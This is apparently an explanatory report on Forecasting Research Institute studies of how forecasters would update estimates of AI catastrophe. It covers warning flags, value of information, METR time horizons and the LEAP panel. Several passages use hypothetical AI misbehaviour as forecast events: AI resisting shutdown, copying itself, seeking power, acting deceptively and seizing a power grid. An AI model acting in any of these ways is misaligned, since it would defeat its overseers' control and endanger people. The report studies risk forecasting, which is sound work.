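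As with METR's question, a median can hide individual updates in opposite directions. Whether growth would exceed 15% in a year by 2070 was the most informative question in the collaboration for the concerned participants, with a median POM VOI of 8.93%. Yet their median estimate would be 26% after a yes and about 20% after a no. A concerned participant with the alias Xander explained that he would lower his estimate to about 25% if humanity survived such a year, because very advanced AI would already have to exist without having killed everyone. Others could reasonably take the same growth as a sign that the dangerous period had begun. For the skeptics, such growth was closer to an ordinary red flag, since they gave it a 2% chance and it would have raised their median fivefold.

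### What evaluators could settle

The question of whether evaluators would find self-copying AI was the best one for bringing skeptics and concerned participants closer together, although Rosenberg and colleagues expected it to close only about 5% of the gap between them. The skeptics doubted theoretical arguments for AI risk but would take a real demonstration seriously, and the concerned participants would be somewhat reassured if evaluators found none.

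Rosenberg and colleagues offer several reasons why no question did better. The years to 2030 are a small part of the time to 2100, the skeptics' low estimates limit how far they can expect to move, and FRI may have failed to find the best questions. People could also picture different events when they read the same question, which would keep their conditional forecasts from converging. If the question is about an AI resisting being shut down, a worried person may picture it defying a powerful government, while a skeptic may picture a harmless incident that technically meets the criteria.

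More generally, the Forecasting Research Institute points out that if a single question could be expected to remove most of a large disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less. A flag could still bring them together if it happened.

### When peers change their minds

For each camp, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was about its own peers. For the skeptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would come to give AI extinction at least a 5% chance. For the concerned camp, it was whether respected alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Neither camp would have changed its forecast much in response to the other's peers. The skeptics' median forecast would not have moved if the alignment researchers had become less worried, and the concerned camp's would have risen from 25% to 28% if superforecasters had become more worried.

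Rosenberg and colleagues think the main explanation is that people treat their peers' opinions as evidence. If careful people you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably learned something important. People may instead like to agree with their own group, and the study could not separate the two explanations.

Events in which a forecaster's peers change their minds make poor flags. The superforecasters' question meets the formal conditions, with a 5% chance and a tenfold rise, but it leaves open what the superforecasters would have seen to change their minds. If every member of a group is waiting for the others to do so, nobody has named any evidence about AI. An interviewer who gets such an answer could ask what would change those peers' minds and record that event instead.

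### Where the good news is

The trees study produced almost no green flags, as expected, since its interviews asked mainly for bad news. The closest candidate among the experts is that no developer has to shut down a power-seeking system by 2050. That would lower their estimates to about 0.6 times their starting value, from 17% to roughly 10%. But the five experts who answered gave it a 46% chance, so it would hardly surprise them. The absence of a shutdown could also mean that developers saw power-seeking behavior and kept the system running.

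A clean record from evaluators is an even weaker candidate for a green flag, because the concerned camp already expects it and it would lower their estimate of AI risk only slightly. Their median forecast gave a 75% chance that METR or a similar group would not report self-copying AI by 2030, in which case their risk estimate would be about 23%.

The most plainly reassuring event the superforecasters rated was OpenAI announcing by mid-2027 that it had solved the main technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people. It scored highest of the ten popular questions taken from forecasting sites, but its mean POM VOI was only 0.28%, and FRI did not ask the experts about it.

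The real green flags are in the adversarial collaboration. The concerned camp's largest was a solution to alignment, which they gave a 5% chance. They gave a six-month pause the same chance, and it would have lowered their median estimate of AI risk from 25% to 9%. A fall in AI investment was somewhat more likely, at 12%, and would have lowered the median to 10%. Concerned people can therefore readily name good news that would change their minds. A fall in investment was also the skeptics' best green flag. They gave it a 5% chance, and it would have halved their median, though only from 0.1% to 0.05%.

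### Why the camps look for different things

Both studies suggest that skeptics respond more to demonstrated harm, while concerned people respond more to news about alignment and, in the trees study, about advanced capabilities. The contrast is clearest in questions that one camp ranked near the top and the other near the bottom. The experts, but not the superforecasters, found the absence of aligned AGI and the arrival of AI that matches human experts very informative. The superforecasters found cheap extinction-level pathogens informative, but the experts' average relative risk for that question was 0.8.

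Part of the explanation is that both camps already expect very capable AI. In the collaboration, the median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The skeptics still put the risk at about 0.1%, so news that such AI had arrived would mostly confirm their view. The two camps disagree about what happens next. The skeptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned camp.

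The skeptics also tended to regard alignment as an ordinary technical problem that people would solve when they needed to. Someone with this view would learn little from a solution, which they expect, or from the lack of one so far, which they attribute to the problem not being urgent yet. The skeptics doubt that AI could kill everyone before governments responded, so evidence that a technology could kill everyone, or that people had failed to respond to a million deaths, is directly relevant to them.

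The concerned participants think the danger begins once AI is much more capable than people and nobody can make it share human aims. They often compared this to the arrival of humans, which drove many large mammals to extinction. A deadly accident would therefore do little to change their beliefs. Progress on alignment could remove the source of the danger, so their largest updates are toward lower risk.

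The two camps' answers overlap. Of the 21 experts FRI interviewed for the trees study, 15 named warning signs related to alignment, but 10 also named concrete harms. The experts' highest-scoring question for 2030 was about disempowerment, which is a harm, while the superforecasters' most robust later question was about power-seeking, which need not hurt anybody. McCaslin and colleagues accept that their samples are too small to rule out chance. They also can't tell whether the camps differ because of their views on risk or because one is made up of professional forecasters and the other of specialists.

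If the pattern is real, skeptics might not change their minds until much of the damage had been done, because many of the events that would persuade them involve large numbers of deaths or people losing basic rights. The main exception on their list is evaluators finding a dangerous ability in a test, possibly before any system had used it to do harm.

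## How flags compare with ordinary leading indicators

Most people who follow AI watch numbers that change every few months, such as benchmark scores, investment, revenue and the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish. People track these leading indicators because they tend to change before the outcome they want to predict. Leading indicators usually shift a forecaster's estimate of AI risk a little at a time, whereas a flag may barely affect it for years and then change it greatly in a day.

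The best-known leading indicator is METR's time horizon. METR gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, and rates each by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length it completes 80% of the time. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the 50% horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. A forecaster who expects this trend to continue has already allowed for the next model's higher score, so a score on trend should hardly change her estimate of AI risk.

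The same data series can include both ordinary readings and flags. A reading is a flag when it is far from what a person expected and would change their P(U) a lot. In the adversarial collaboration, further growth in AI investment would have surprised nobody, but a fall by 2030 was the skeptics' best green flag, which would have cut the concerned camp's median P(U) from 25% to 10%.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

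Doctors judge a test by its sensitivity, the share of sick people who test positive, and its specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative. For a warning sign of AI catastrophe, sensitivity is the share of catastrophic futures in which the sign appears first, and specificity is the share of safe futures in which it never appears. Nobody can measure either one, because no such catastrophe has happened, but we can calculate both from a forecaster's own probabilities. For an event c and a catastrophe U, sensitivity is the share of her total probability of U that comes from futures in which c happens, P(c) × P(U|c) / P(U).

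The table uses an invented forecaster who puts the risk at 2%. Of 10,000 equally likely futures, 200 end in catastrophe and 9,800 do not.

| Event | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct silences | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red flag: an AI seizes a country's power grid | 40 | 160 | 10 | 9,790 | 80% | 1.6% |
| Leading indicator: AI revenue passes a set level | 140 | 60 | 4,900 | 4,900 | 2.8% | 1.2% |
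| AI gains an ability that nearly every route to catastrophe needs | 198 | 2 | 5,880 | 3,920 | 3.3% | 0.05% |

The red flag has a specificity of 99.9% but a sensitivity of only 20%. If it appears, a forecaster can be nearly certain of catastrophe, but it never appears in four-fifths of the catastrophic futures. The revenue threshold has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 50%, so revenue crosses it in most of the catastrophic futures and also in half of the safe ones.

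Political scientists have names for these patterns in process tracing, a method for working out how a particular event came about. Finding a suspect holding a smoking gun is strong evidence of guilt, but most murderers are never found that way, so the lack of one doesn't clear a suspect. This is a "smoking gun" test. Checking whether the suspect was in town on the day of the murder is a "hoop" test. A suspect who wasn't there is almost certainly innocent, but being there is only weak evidence of guilt because thousands of other people were there too. The red flag in the table is a smoking gun test, and the necessary ability is a hoop test. The revenue threshold is a "straw in the wind", which means it is weak evidence either way.

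A failed hoop test can be a green flag if the forecaster was almost sure that AI would pass it. In the table, the ability fails to appear in 39% of futures, which is too common to count as a flag. If the ability appeared in 95% of the safe futures as well, its absence would have a 5% chance and would lower her estimate from 2% to 0.4%. The fall in AI investment may have been a green flag of this kind for some participants, if they thought most routes to catastrophe required continued investment.

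The three events score about 14%, 1.6% and 9% of maximum VOI. The flag scores highest only because its hits make up a fifth of a small total risk. A flag ten times rarer, with four hits and one false alarm, would raise her estimate to the same level but score 1.3%, slightly less than the revenue threshold's 1.6%.

The flag's specificity also depends on whoever reports it. Suppose the power-grid event happens in 50 of the 10,000 futures, and investigators wrongly announce it in 1% of the others. About 100 of the 150 announcements would be false, so hearing one should move the forecaster to about 28%, not 80%. Even a small error rate can make a report of a rare event much weaker evidence, though it would hardly matter for a common event. This is a reason to word flags so that several independent people can check them.

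### Interview questions against popular ones

After its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute said later research should aim to find out how useful existing early-warning indicators were and to produce better ones. The trees study compared its own questions with some existing ones, but the result doesn't necessarily show how unusual events compare with ordinary indicators.

McCaslin and colleagues collected 265 questions about AI from public forecasting sites, 253 of them from Metaculus and Manifold. They chose ten popular ones, judging popularity mainly by the number of participants because a few very active users can inflate trading volume. They excluded questions that asked directly about AI causing extinction, and limited how many came from well-known writers, whose followers take part whatever the question. The final ten included a famous bet on whether a machine would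 pass the Turing test by 2029, and questions about chess, films made by AI, robot football and brain emulation.

Seven or eight skeptical superforecasters rated each of these questions and the thirteen interview questions. The interview questions had a ninefold advantage for events due by 2030, which was statistically significant (p = 0.025), and an elevenfold advantage for later events, which was not (p = 0.10). The elevenfold ratio compares only six questions with four, and most of it comes from the question about mass deaths. Without that question, the published averages give a ratio of less than five.

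The result is still fairly consistent across questions. Nine of the thirteen interview questions scored higher than every popular one, and the questions about chess and films scored 0.00%. However, the interview questions had an advantage because the same superforecasters had helped choose the finalists, and the popular questions weren't chosen to suit them. That advantage may have been small, since the superforecasters' quick scores hardly predicted their later ones.

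Only skeptics rated the full set. The concerned experts might have rated the popular questions higher as a whole than the skeptics did, but they rated only two of them. The Turing test bet came last among their questions for 2030, while the question of whether AI would match human experts in a test by 2040 scored 4.19%, above three of the five later interview questions they rated.

Even a perfect version of this study would not have tested flags against leading indicators. The superforecasters gave the interview questions an average chance of about 30%, so few of those questions were flags, and most of the popular questions were about single achievements that nobody tracks as a series. The question closest to an ordinary leading indicator, on revenue from deep learning, came from an interview, so it counted toward the group that did better. A real test would need a list of flags, a list of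 thresholds on tracked series, and forecasts from both camps on all of them. It would also need a measure besides VOI, which is lower for an event because it is rare.

### Why progress in AI moves risk estimates so little

In the adversarial collaboration, the Forecasting Research Institute found that near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes, although people often discuss them. Both camps already expected very capable AI by 2100, so another impressive model may only confirm what they expected.

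Deep-learning revenue is an exception, since it ranked second among the superforecasters' questions for 2030, ahead of deceptive AI and extinction-level pathogens. This is possibly because some skeptics doubt that AI will transform the economy soon, and several years of doubling revenue would be hard to reconcile with that view. But the question's average z-score was slightly below zero, and it received zeros in the quick round, so the typical respondent probably found it unremarkable.

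The experts also had an exception, which was their second most informative question for 2030: whether AI would be buying more than $1 million of goods and services a year by itself. They found this ordinary commercial statistic more informative than the discovery that a leading laboratory's AI had behaved deceptively. They gave that discovery an average probability of 66%, and it would have raised their estimates only slightly.

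McCaslin and colleagues suggest that governments which mostly monitor capabilities and investment may be overvaluing those signals as evidence about extinction. The forecasting sites' questions also favor these topics. When FRI's staff sorted questions by topic, capabilities and investment accounted for 48% of the labels on the sites' questions and harms for 7%, compared with 36% and 20% for the interview questions. Eleven experts are a weak basis for advice to governments, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge. Capability trends can also show *when* a dangerous system might arrive, which a government needs to know even if the trends barely change its view of whether the system will cause a catastrophe.

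### What an expert panel tracks

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now runs a large survey, LEAP, built mostly around ordinary indicators. The survey aims to map the views of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public, according to its working paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public make forecasts every month for three years, according to a summary of FRI's launch post. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the fourth round, which covered AI's use in AI research, technology companies' valuations and hiring, and the building of very large data centers.

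The next table comes from the eighth round, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results. The impact scale goes up to 10, which is the impact of the rise of humans. Electricity is at 8 and credit cards are at 7.

| LEAP forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
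| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 (median) | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| AI's impact by 2040, in mid-2025 (mean) | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| The same, in spring 2026 (mean) | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Share expecting a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

The forecasts for 2026 show how quickly a leading indicator can reveal errors in forecasts. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, already close to that forecast. If the 80% horizon doubled every 131 days, like the 50% horizon, it would go from the Mythos figure to eight hours in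 about six months, years before the median expert's date.

These results are weak evidence about catastrophe, because the impact scale measures the size of AI's effects, whether good or bad. The superforecasters, whose impact forecasts rose the most, were also the group most likely to expect a positive effect on the country. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about danger separately. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that in the panel's ninth round, the experts' estimate for a catastrophe involving AI was 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Comparing those figures with the time-horizon forecasts doesn't show how the two depend on each other. To show that, panelists would have to estimate the risk if the horizon reached, for example, forty hours by 2028.

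The same post introduces a dashboard on which a group of leading AI models forecasts catastrophic risks almost in real time. This turns P(U) into a series that people can follow daily. The dashboard can show that the models' estimate has risen after a news event, but it gives no early feedback on whether the estimate was good.

Some LEAP questions depend on the panel's own later opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked when most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, and the median expert answered 2050, assuming it happens before 2100. FRI had earlier asked what share of the panel would choose each of three descriptions of AI progress in 2030. Early reports treated the answers as probabilities that the scenarios would happen, and FRI revised the reports after readers objected, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. For both indicators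 and flags, a forecast of how many people will say something is true is a poor substitute for a forecast of whether it will be true.

### How steady the readings are

A leading indicator has to be accurate enough that a change in its value reflects a change in the world. The time horizon has become less dependable in this way as models have improved. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file as of October 6, 2026. The 50% horizon is about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released three months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. Between the same two models, the 80% horizon rose only from about 49 to 70 minutes. Opus 4.6 could already do some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few tasks that it failed. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes David Rein of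 METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

METR's time-horizon estimates also change when METR changes its tasks, even if the models stay the same. In its January 2026 revision, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. The tracking isn't really continuous either, since METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure some models late or not at all.

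Forecasters can put more trust in the trend in METR's time horizons, such as a doubling every few months, than in any single value, such as a current horizon of twelve hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person usually differs from another, every horizon would be 2.3 times too long or too short.

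Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not be equally difficult, either. Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. So going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Someone who updated by the same amount for each doubling would have overreacted to the earlier doublings.

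METR has responded by measuring more kinds of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new evaluations of abilities that matter for AI research and, according to its full title, are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying an account in MIT Technology Review, describes longer and more open-ended tasks. When models had to design new evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the results useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Gains on tasks that a computer can mark may not carry over to work that needs judgment.

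### Frequent feedback or decisive evidence

The main advantage of leading indicators is that forecasters soon find out whether they were right. Dozens of questions about horizons, revenue and data centers can resolve within a couple of years, and a forecaster who keeps erring in one direction can correct for it. Flags give almost no such feedback. Suppose one forecaster gives a flag a 0.5% chance and another gives it 5%. If it doesn't happen, the evidence favors the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.05 (0.995 divided by 0.95). To favor the first forecaster by two to one, it would take about fifteen independent flags with the same pair of forecasts, none of which happened.

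However, good short-term scores are only indirect evidence that a forecaster is right about the end of the century. FRI expects most of the collaboration's questions to close in 2030, but leaves open how much people should then trust the more accurate camp's estimate for 2100. A superforecaster could predict revenue accurately and still misjudge whether an advanced AI would want to harm anyone.

Leading indicators also seldom settle an argument, because people can fit the same trend into very different views. In November 2026, for example, Naam's blog post *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argued from internal OpenAI and Google data that AI was far weaker at real research than benchmarks imply. The length of real tasks that AI could do inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate had grown much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Zvi's post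 that month, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, drew on a METR study of Anthropic and concluded that AI was already speeding up its own development and that time was running out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Both bloggers had real data, and they could follow their charts for years without agreeing.

A well-chosen flag is better at exposing that kind of disagreement, because each side has said beforehand what the event would mean. It seems best to use leading indicators to test forecasters and estimate dates, and flags to commit people to changing their minds about the danger, since neither works well for the other's purposes.

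### Whether a red flag comes too late

Many of the events that would persuade skeptics are themselves disasters, so a red flag may come too late for much to be done. More generally, Karger and colleagues think short-term forecasts help only if the predicted events are true precursors of the danger and suggest some way to reduce it.

One way to get an earlier warning is to set the flag at a threshold that would probably be crossed before the disaster, as METR's question about self-copying does, but this produces more false alarms. Suppose the invented forecaster at 2% thinks testers might find an AI able to take over a power grid, and that this would happen in 120 of her 200 catastrophic futures and 480 of the safe ones. The finding would occur in three times as many catastrophic futures as the actual seizure of a grid and leave more time to act. However, it would raise her probability of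 catastrophe only to 20%, instead of 80%, and false alarms would increase from 10 to 480.

Whether that trade-off is a bad one depends on how sure people must be before they act. Several of FRI's skeptics set a low threshold. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that governments should respond in the same way to a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing most of humanity. For them, a finding that raises the estimate from 0.1% to 1% may be enough, and they would gain nothing by waiting for near certainty. A legislature that has to persuade doubters, or a company that would lose billions by stopping, may want much stronger evidence.

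Thresholds on precursors again raise the measurement problem. In the study that Zvi discusses, METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, on her reading of the report and Anthropic's safety policy, progress had apparently already crossed the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration". METR's interval was too wide to show whether progress had passed 1.5 or 2.5 times the old rate. Anthropic also redacted the report's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders could not fully check METR's conclusions.

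If a flag depends on a noisy measure crossing a threshold, the forecasting question needs a rule for handling the noise. It could require the whole confidence interval to lie above the threshold, two evaluators to agree, or the AI to complete one clearly defined, named task. It should also specify the version of the test, since a new set of tasks could otherwise trigger the flag without any change in AI.

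### Indicators that move together

Someone who follows many indicators can easily count the same evidence more than once. Better models tend to bring higher benchmark scores, longer time horizons, more revenue and more investment, so all four may rise for the same reason. If a forecaster gives catastrophe a 2% chance and then sees an event three times as likely in catastrophic futures as in safe ones, her estimate should rise to about 6%. A second event of the same strength should raise it to 15.5% if the two events are independent within each kind of future. If the first event always led to the second, her estimate should stay at about 6%.

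FRI did not ask the collaboration's participants how their cruxes were related, so it says it doesn't know how they would respond to several at once. Asking would take a lot of work, since the scenario tree in the trees study needed sixteen combinations for four events, and ten events would need 1,024. AI models could make that many forecasts with little effort, but Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when FRI tested models about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The people its author spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the models were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

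Flags are correlated too. If a leading laboratory had to shut down an AI that was seeking power, a forecaster should think it more likely that evaluators will find self-copying. If they do find it soon afterwards, that second flag should change her beliefs less than it would have alone. A list of ten red flags may therefore contain only three or four independent surprises.

Leading indicators do poorly as cruxes, but they are also useful because they can change how likely a flag is. Suppose a skeptic puts the risk at 0.1%, gives METR's self-copying finding a 1% chance, and would raise her estimate to 1% if the finding came. Over two years, models get steadily better at the separate steps involved, such as renting servers and copying files, and she raises the chance of the finding to 20%. If her forecasts of the risk with and without the finding have not changed, her overall estimate should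 already have risen to about 0.27%. The finding itself would then raise it less than fourfold instead of tenfold, because part of the increase had already happened. If her estimate had stayed at 0.1% throughout, she would have to explain which of her conditional forecasts she had lowered, and why.

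## Whether people update as they said they would

Someone who names a flag is predicting their own future beliefs as well as an event. When a skeptic says that a finding by METR's testers would raise her estimate from 0.1% to 1%, she could be wrong about how much the finding should change it, or she could be right and then fail to change it. FRI has some evidence on how stable such numbers are, because it asked people some of the same questions twice. There is much less evidence on whether people update as they said they would.

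### Answers that contradict each other

McCaslin and colleagues report that forecasters in the trees study often exceeded the ceiling on relative risk at first. The researchers call this the conjunction fallacy, which means judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. For example, a forecaster might put AI extinction at 0.1% and some disaster at 5%, then say that the disaster would raise her estimate of extinction to 4%. That implies a 0.2% chance that both happen, which is higher than the 0.1% she gave extinction alone.

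The survey prompted forecasters to revise such answers only once per question, and staff then followed up on the cases that remained. The forecaster above could correct her answers by changing any of the three numbers, and the quickest correction might not reflect what she believes. The published answers may therefore be more coherent than the forecasters' beliefs. The interviews had a similar but smaller problem. One interviewee gave incoherent probabilities for three events, and FRI left those probabilities out of its average.

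Longer chains of conditional forecasts can also be inconsistent with the forecaster's overall estimate. In May 2023, a group of superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's argument that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The argument has six steps, and the probability of each assumes that the earlier ones hold. The group gave the steps probabilities of 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to about 0.2%, yet its overall estimate was 1%. Pooling could explain some of the gap, because the group's figures for each step can come from different people. But a fivefold difference is larger than most of the average updates in the trees study.

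### The same questions two months apart

FRI has two sets of the superforecasters' answers to thirteen of the trees study's 75 questions. One set contains the one-minute answers from the quick round. The other contains considered answers that took about 20 minutes each, most of them given two months later. McCaslin and colleagues measured the correlation between the two sets, where 1 would mean that the answers lined up perfectly and 0 that they were unrelated.

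| | Questions for 2030 | Questions for 2050 to 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for the event's probability | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| Correlation for the risk if the event happens | 0.2 | 0.92 |
| Correlation for value of information | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| Median probability of an event, quick round | 12% | 10% |
| Median probability of an event, considered round | 23% | 25% |

For the 2030 questions, people's quick answers barely predicted how informative they would later find an event. Scores from the two rounds matched well for only two people, and for five people the correlation was near zero or slightly negative.

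The later questions look far more reliable, but the 0.99 correlation is probably due largely to one question. The question on mass deaths scored very high in both rounds because of a single outlier, and one extreme value that repeats can produce a high correlation by itself. For the four questions that scored below 1% of the maximum, the correlations were only 0.1 to 0.4. The 0.92 correlation for conditional forecasts may also overstate reliability. In both rounds, someone who starts at 0.001% will give much lower conditional forecasts than someone who starts at 1%, even if neither remembers how much each event was supposed to matter.

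A group average can also stay steady while individual answers change considerably. The average for the question about shutting down a power-seeking system was 1.7% in the quick round and 1.6% in the considered one, although several people had noticeably changed their answers in opposite directions.

The revenue question had ranked last for 2030, with a value of zero from every respondent, and it rose to second, the largest change in rank. With more time, some respondents may have seen a real connection between revenue and risk. Spending 20 minutes on a question about how an event would change your mind may also encourage you to find a way it would, and the scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

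People also gave the events higher probabilities the second time, with the median roughly doubling in both sets. News over the two months could have contributed. So could the detailed criteria, since reading several ways the question could resolve yes may make the event easier to imagine. This matters more for flags than for cruxes, because an event that seems very unlikely after a minute's thought may not seem so unlikely after 20.

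The comparison gives little information about how stable the *considered* answers are. When seven of the superforecasters came back in early 2024 to rate combinations of events, FRI gave each of them a document showing their earlier figures, so that round wasn't an independent repeat. To measure that stability, FRI would need to ask for the same 20-minute answers again without reminding people what they had said.

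### Percentages, odds and very small numbers

In FRI's survey of the public, estimates of AI extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when people gave odds, such as 1 in a million, instead of percentages. A percentage scale draws people toward numbers between 1 and 99, while examples of long odds can draw them toward tiny ones, so either format can bias the answer. The size of the effect surprised FRI's staff, who hadn't given much thought to this kind of framing when they designed the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters might be less affected because they have more practice with probabilities, but most of the red flags in FRI's studies depend on their ability to tell 1% from 0.1%.

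The wording of a deadline can also affect forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI experts, asked about future events in two ways. One version asked for the year by which an event would be 10%, 50% or 90% likely, and the other asked how likely it was within 10, 25 or 50 years. A consistent person's answers to both would lie on the same curve, but the framing affected the answers to every prediction question. The researchers found no clear guidance on which version was more accurate, so they averaged the two.

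Averaging works less well for very small probabilities because the result depends heavily on the method. If one format gives 1% and the other gives one in a million, the plain average is about 0.5% and the geometric mean is 0.01%. A forecaster could call the event a mild surprise or an extraordinary one, depending on which average she used.

The next table shows how a tenfold error in P(c) affects a flag. It uses an imaginary skeptic who gives the skeptics' median answers to METR's self-copying question. She puts the risk at 0.1%, would raise it to 1% after the finding, and gives the finding a 1% chance. The other rows change only the chance of the finding.

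| Chance of the finding | Share of her risk that comes with it | Her estimate if it never comes | POM VOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.099% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.091% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 100% | 0% | 29% |

The jump from 0.1% to 1% is the same in every row, but the question goes from nearly worthless to better than anything in FRI's published averages. The last row is hard to believe, because it implies that if testers found no self-copying AI by 2030, she could be certain that AI would not wipe out humanity by 2100. So if the finding really is 10% likely, either her current estimate is too low or the finding would move her less than she said.

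She is unlikely to discover such an error from experience. Even if she names ten independent events that are each 1% likely, there is a 90% chance that none will happen.

### Why conditional forecasts are hard to check

McCaslin and colleagues concede that nobody knows whether people's conditional forecasts are accurate, and that there is little experimental evidence on the best way to ask for them. One reason is that most conditional forecasts are never tested, because the event they depend on doesn't happen. A researcher would need about a thousand events with a 1% chance each to see ten of them happen. For forecasts about AI extinction, the researcher would then have to wait until 2100 to check whether they were accurate.

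It would be faster to test people on a subject where questions resolve quickly. FRI also ran a conditional trees experiment on baseball games, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest comparing its results with those for AI. A forecaster could estimate how likely a team is to win if it is behind halfway through a game, then check that estimate many times in a season. This would show whether people can handle the logic of conditional forecasts. However, baseball forecasters can look up how often losing teams have recovered, while AI forecasters have no similar record of how often civilizations survive after testers find a self-copying AI.

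For AI, the practical alternative is to wait for an event and see whether the person's new estimate matches the one they predicted. This would show whether the person had meant that prediction, though not whether the estimate was right.

### When unlikely AI results came true

Some events that forecasters thought improbable in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament have already happened. The institute's 2025 paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviewed the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers. AI had advanced faster than either group of forecasters expected, judging by the probabilities they had given to the actual results.

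| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' forecasts were closer than the superforecasters' on all four results. The olympiad result alone favors the experts by a factor of 3.7. Combining all four as if they were independent would give a factor of about 65, but they are far from independent, because better language models helped with all of them. The right factor for all four is probably much nearer 3.7.

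Across the whole set, however, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. Forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Individual forecasters also did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, partly because many questions concerned improbable events that didn't happen. Someone who dismissed every red flag would likewise have an excellent record until one occurred.

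The Forecasting Research Institute also found that accuracy on these questions had close to zero correlation with opinions about long-term risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. This is evidence against treating good short-term forecasters as the best judges of extinction risk, whichever side they favor. It does not show whether anyone changed their mind after being surprised. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, almost three years before the olympiad result. To measure the effect of that surprise, the institute would have to ask the same people for their risk estimates again.

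Even then, an unchanged estimate wouldn't necessarily mean that someone had failed to follow through. Superforecasters thought the olympiad result unlikely enough for it to be a flag, but a flag also needs a conditional forecast. Unless they said beforehand how a gold medal in 2025 would change their estimate of extinction risk, there is no stated update to compare with their later view. A superforecaster could also have been badly wrong about timing and still have little reason to change that estimate. The typical skeptic in the adversarial collaboration already expected very capable AI by 2100, so an early milestone might only mean that it would arrive sooner. A skeptic whose low estimate depended on slow progress, though, should have raised it.

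A better test would be a tournament question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. FRI could ask the superforecasters now what they would think of the risk if he did.

### How much estimates move without a flag

To tell whether an event changed someone's estimate, a researcher needs to know how much that estimate changes without such an event. The best evidence on this comes from the seven superforecasters who rated combinations of events in early 2024. Two of them had roughly quadrupled their estimates since July 2023, though all four events were still unresolved.

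Those increases were larger than the average increases the superforecasters had expected from deceptive AI or from the shutdown of a power-seeking system. If either event had happened during those months, people could easily have attributed the increases to it.

To show whether larger groups update as they said they would, repeated surveys need to measure the risk itself. The ninth round of FRI's expert panel, LEAP, did this, so estimates from later rounds can be compared with its estimates.

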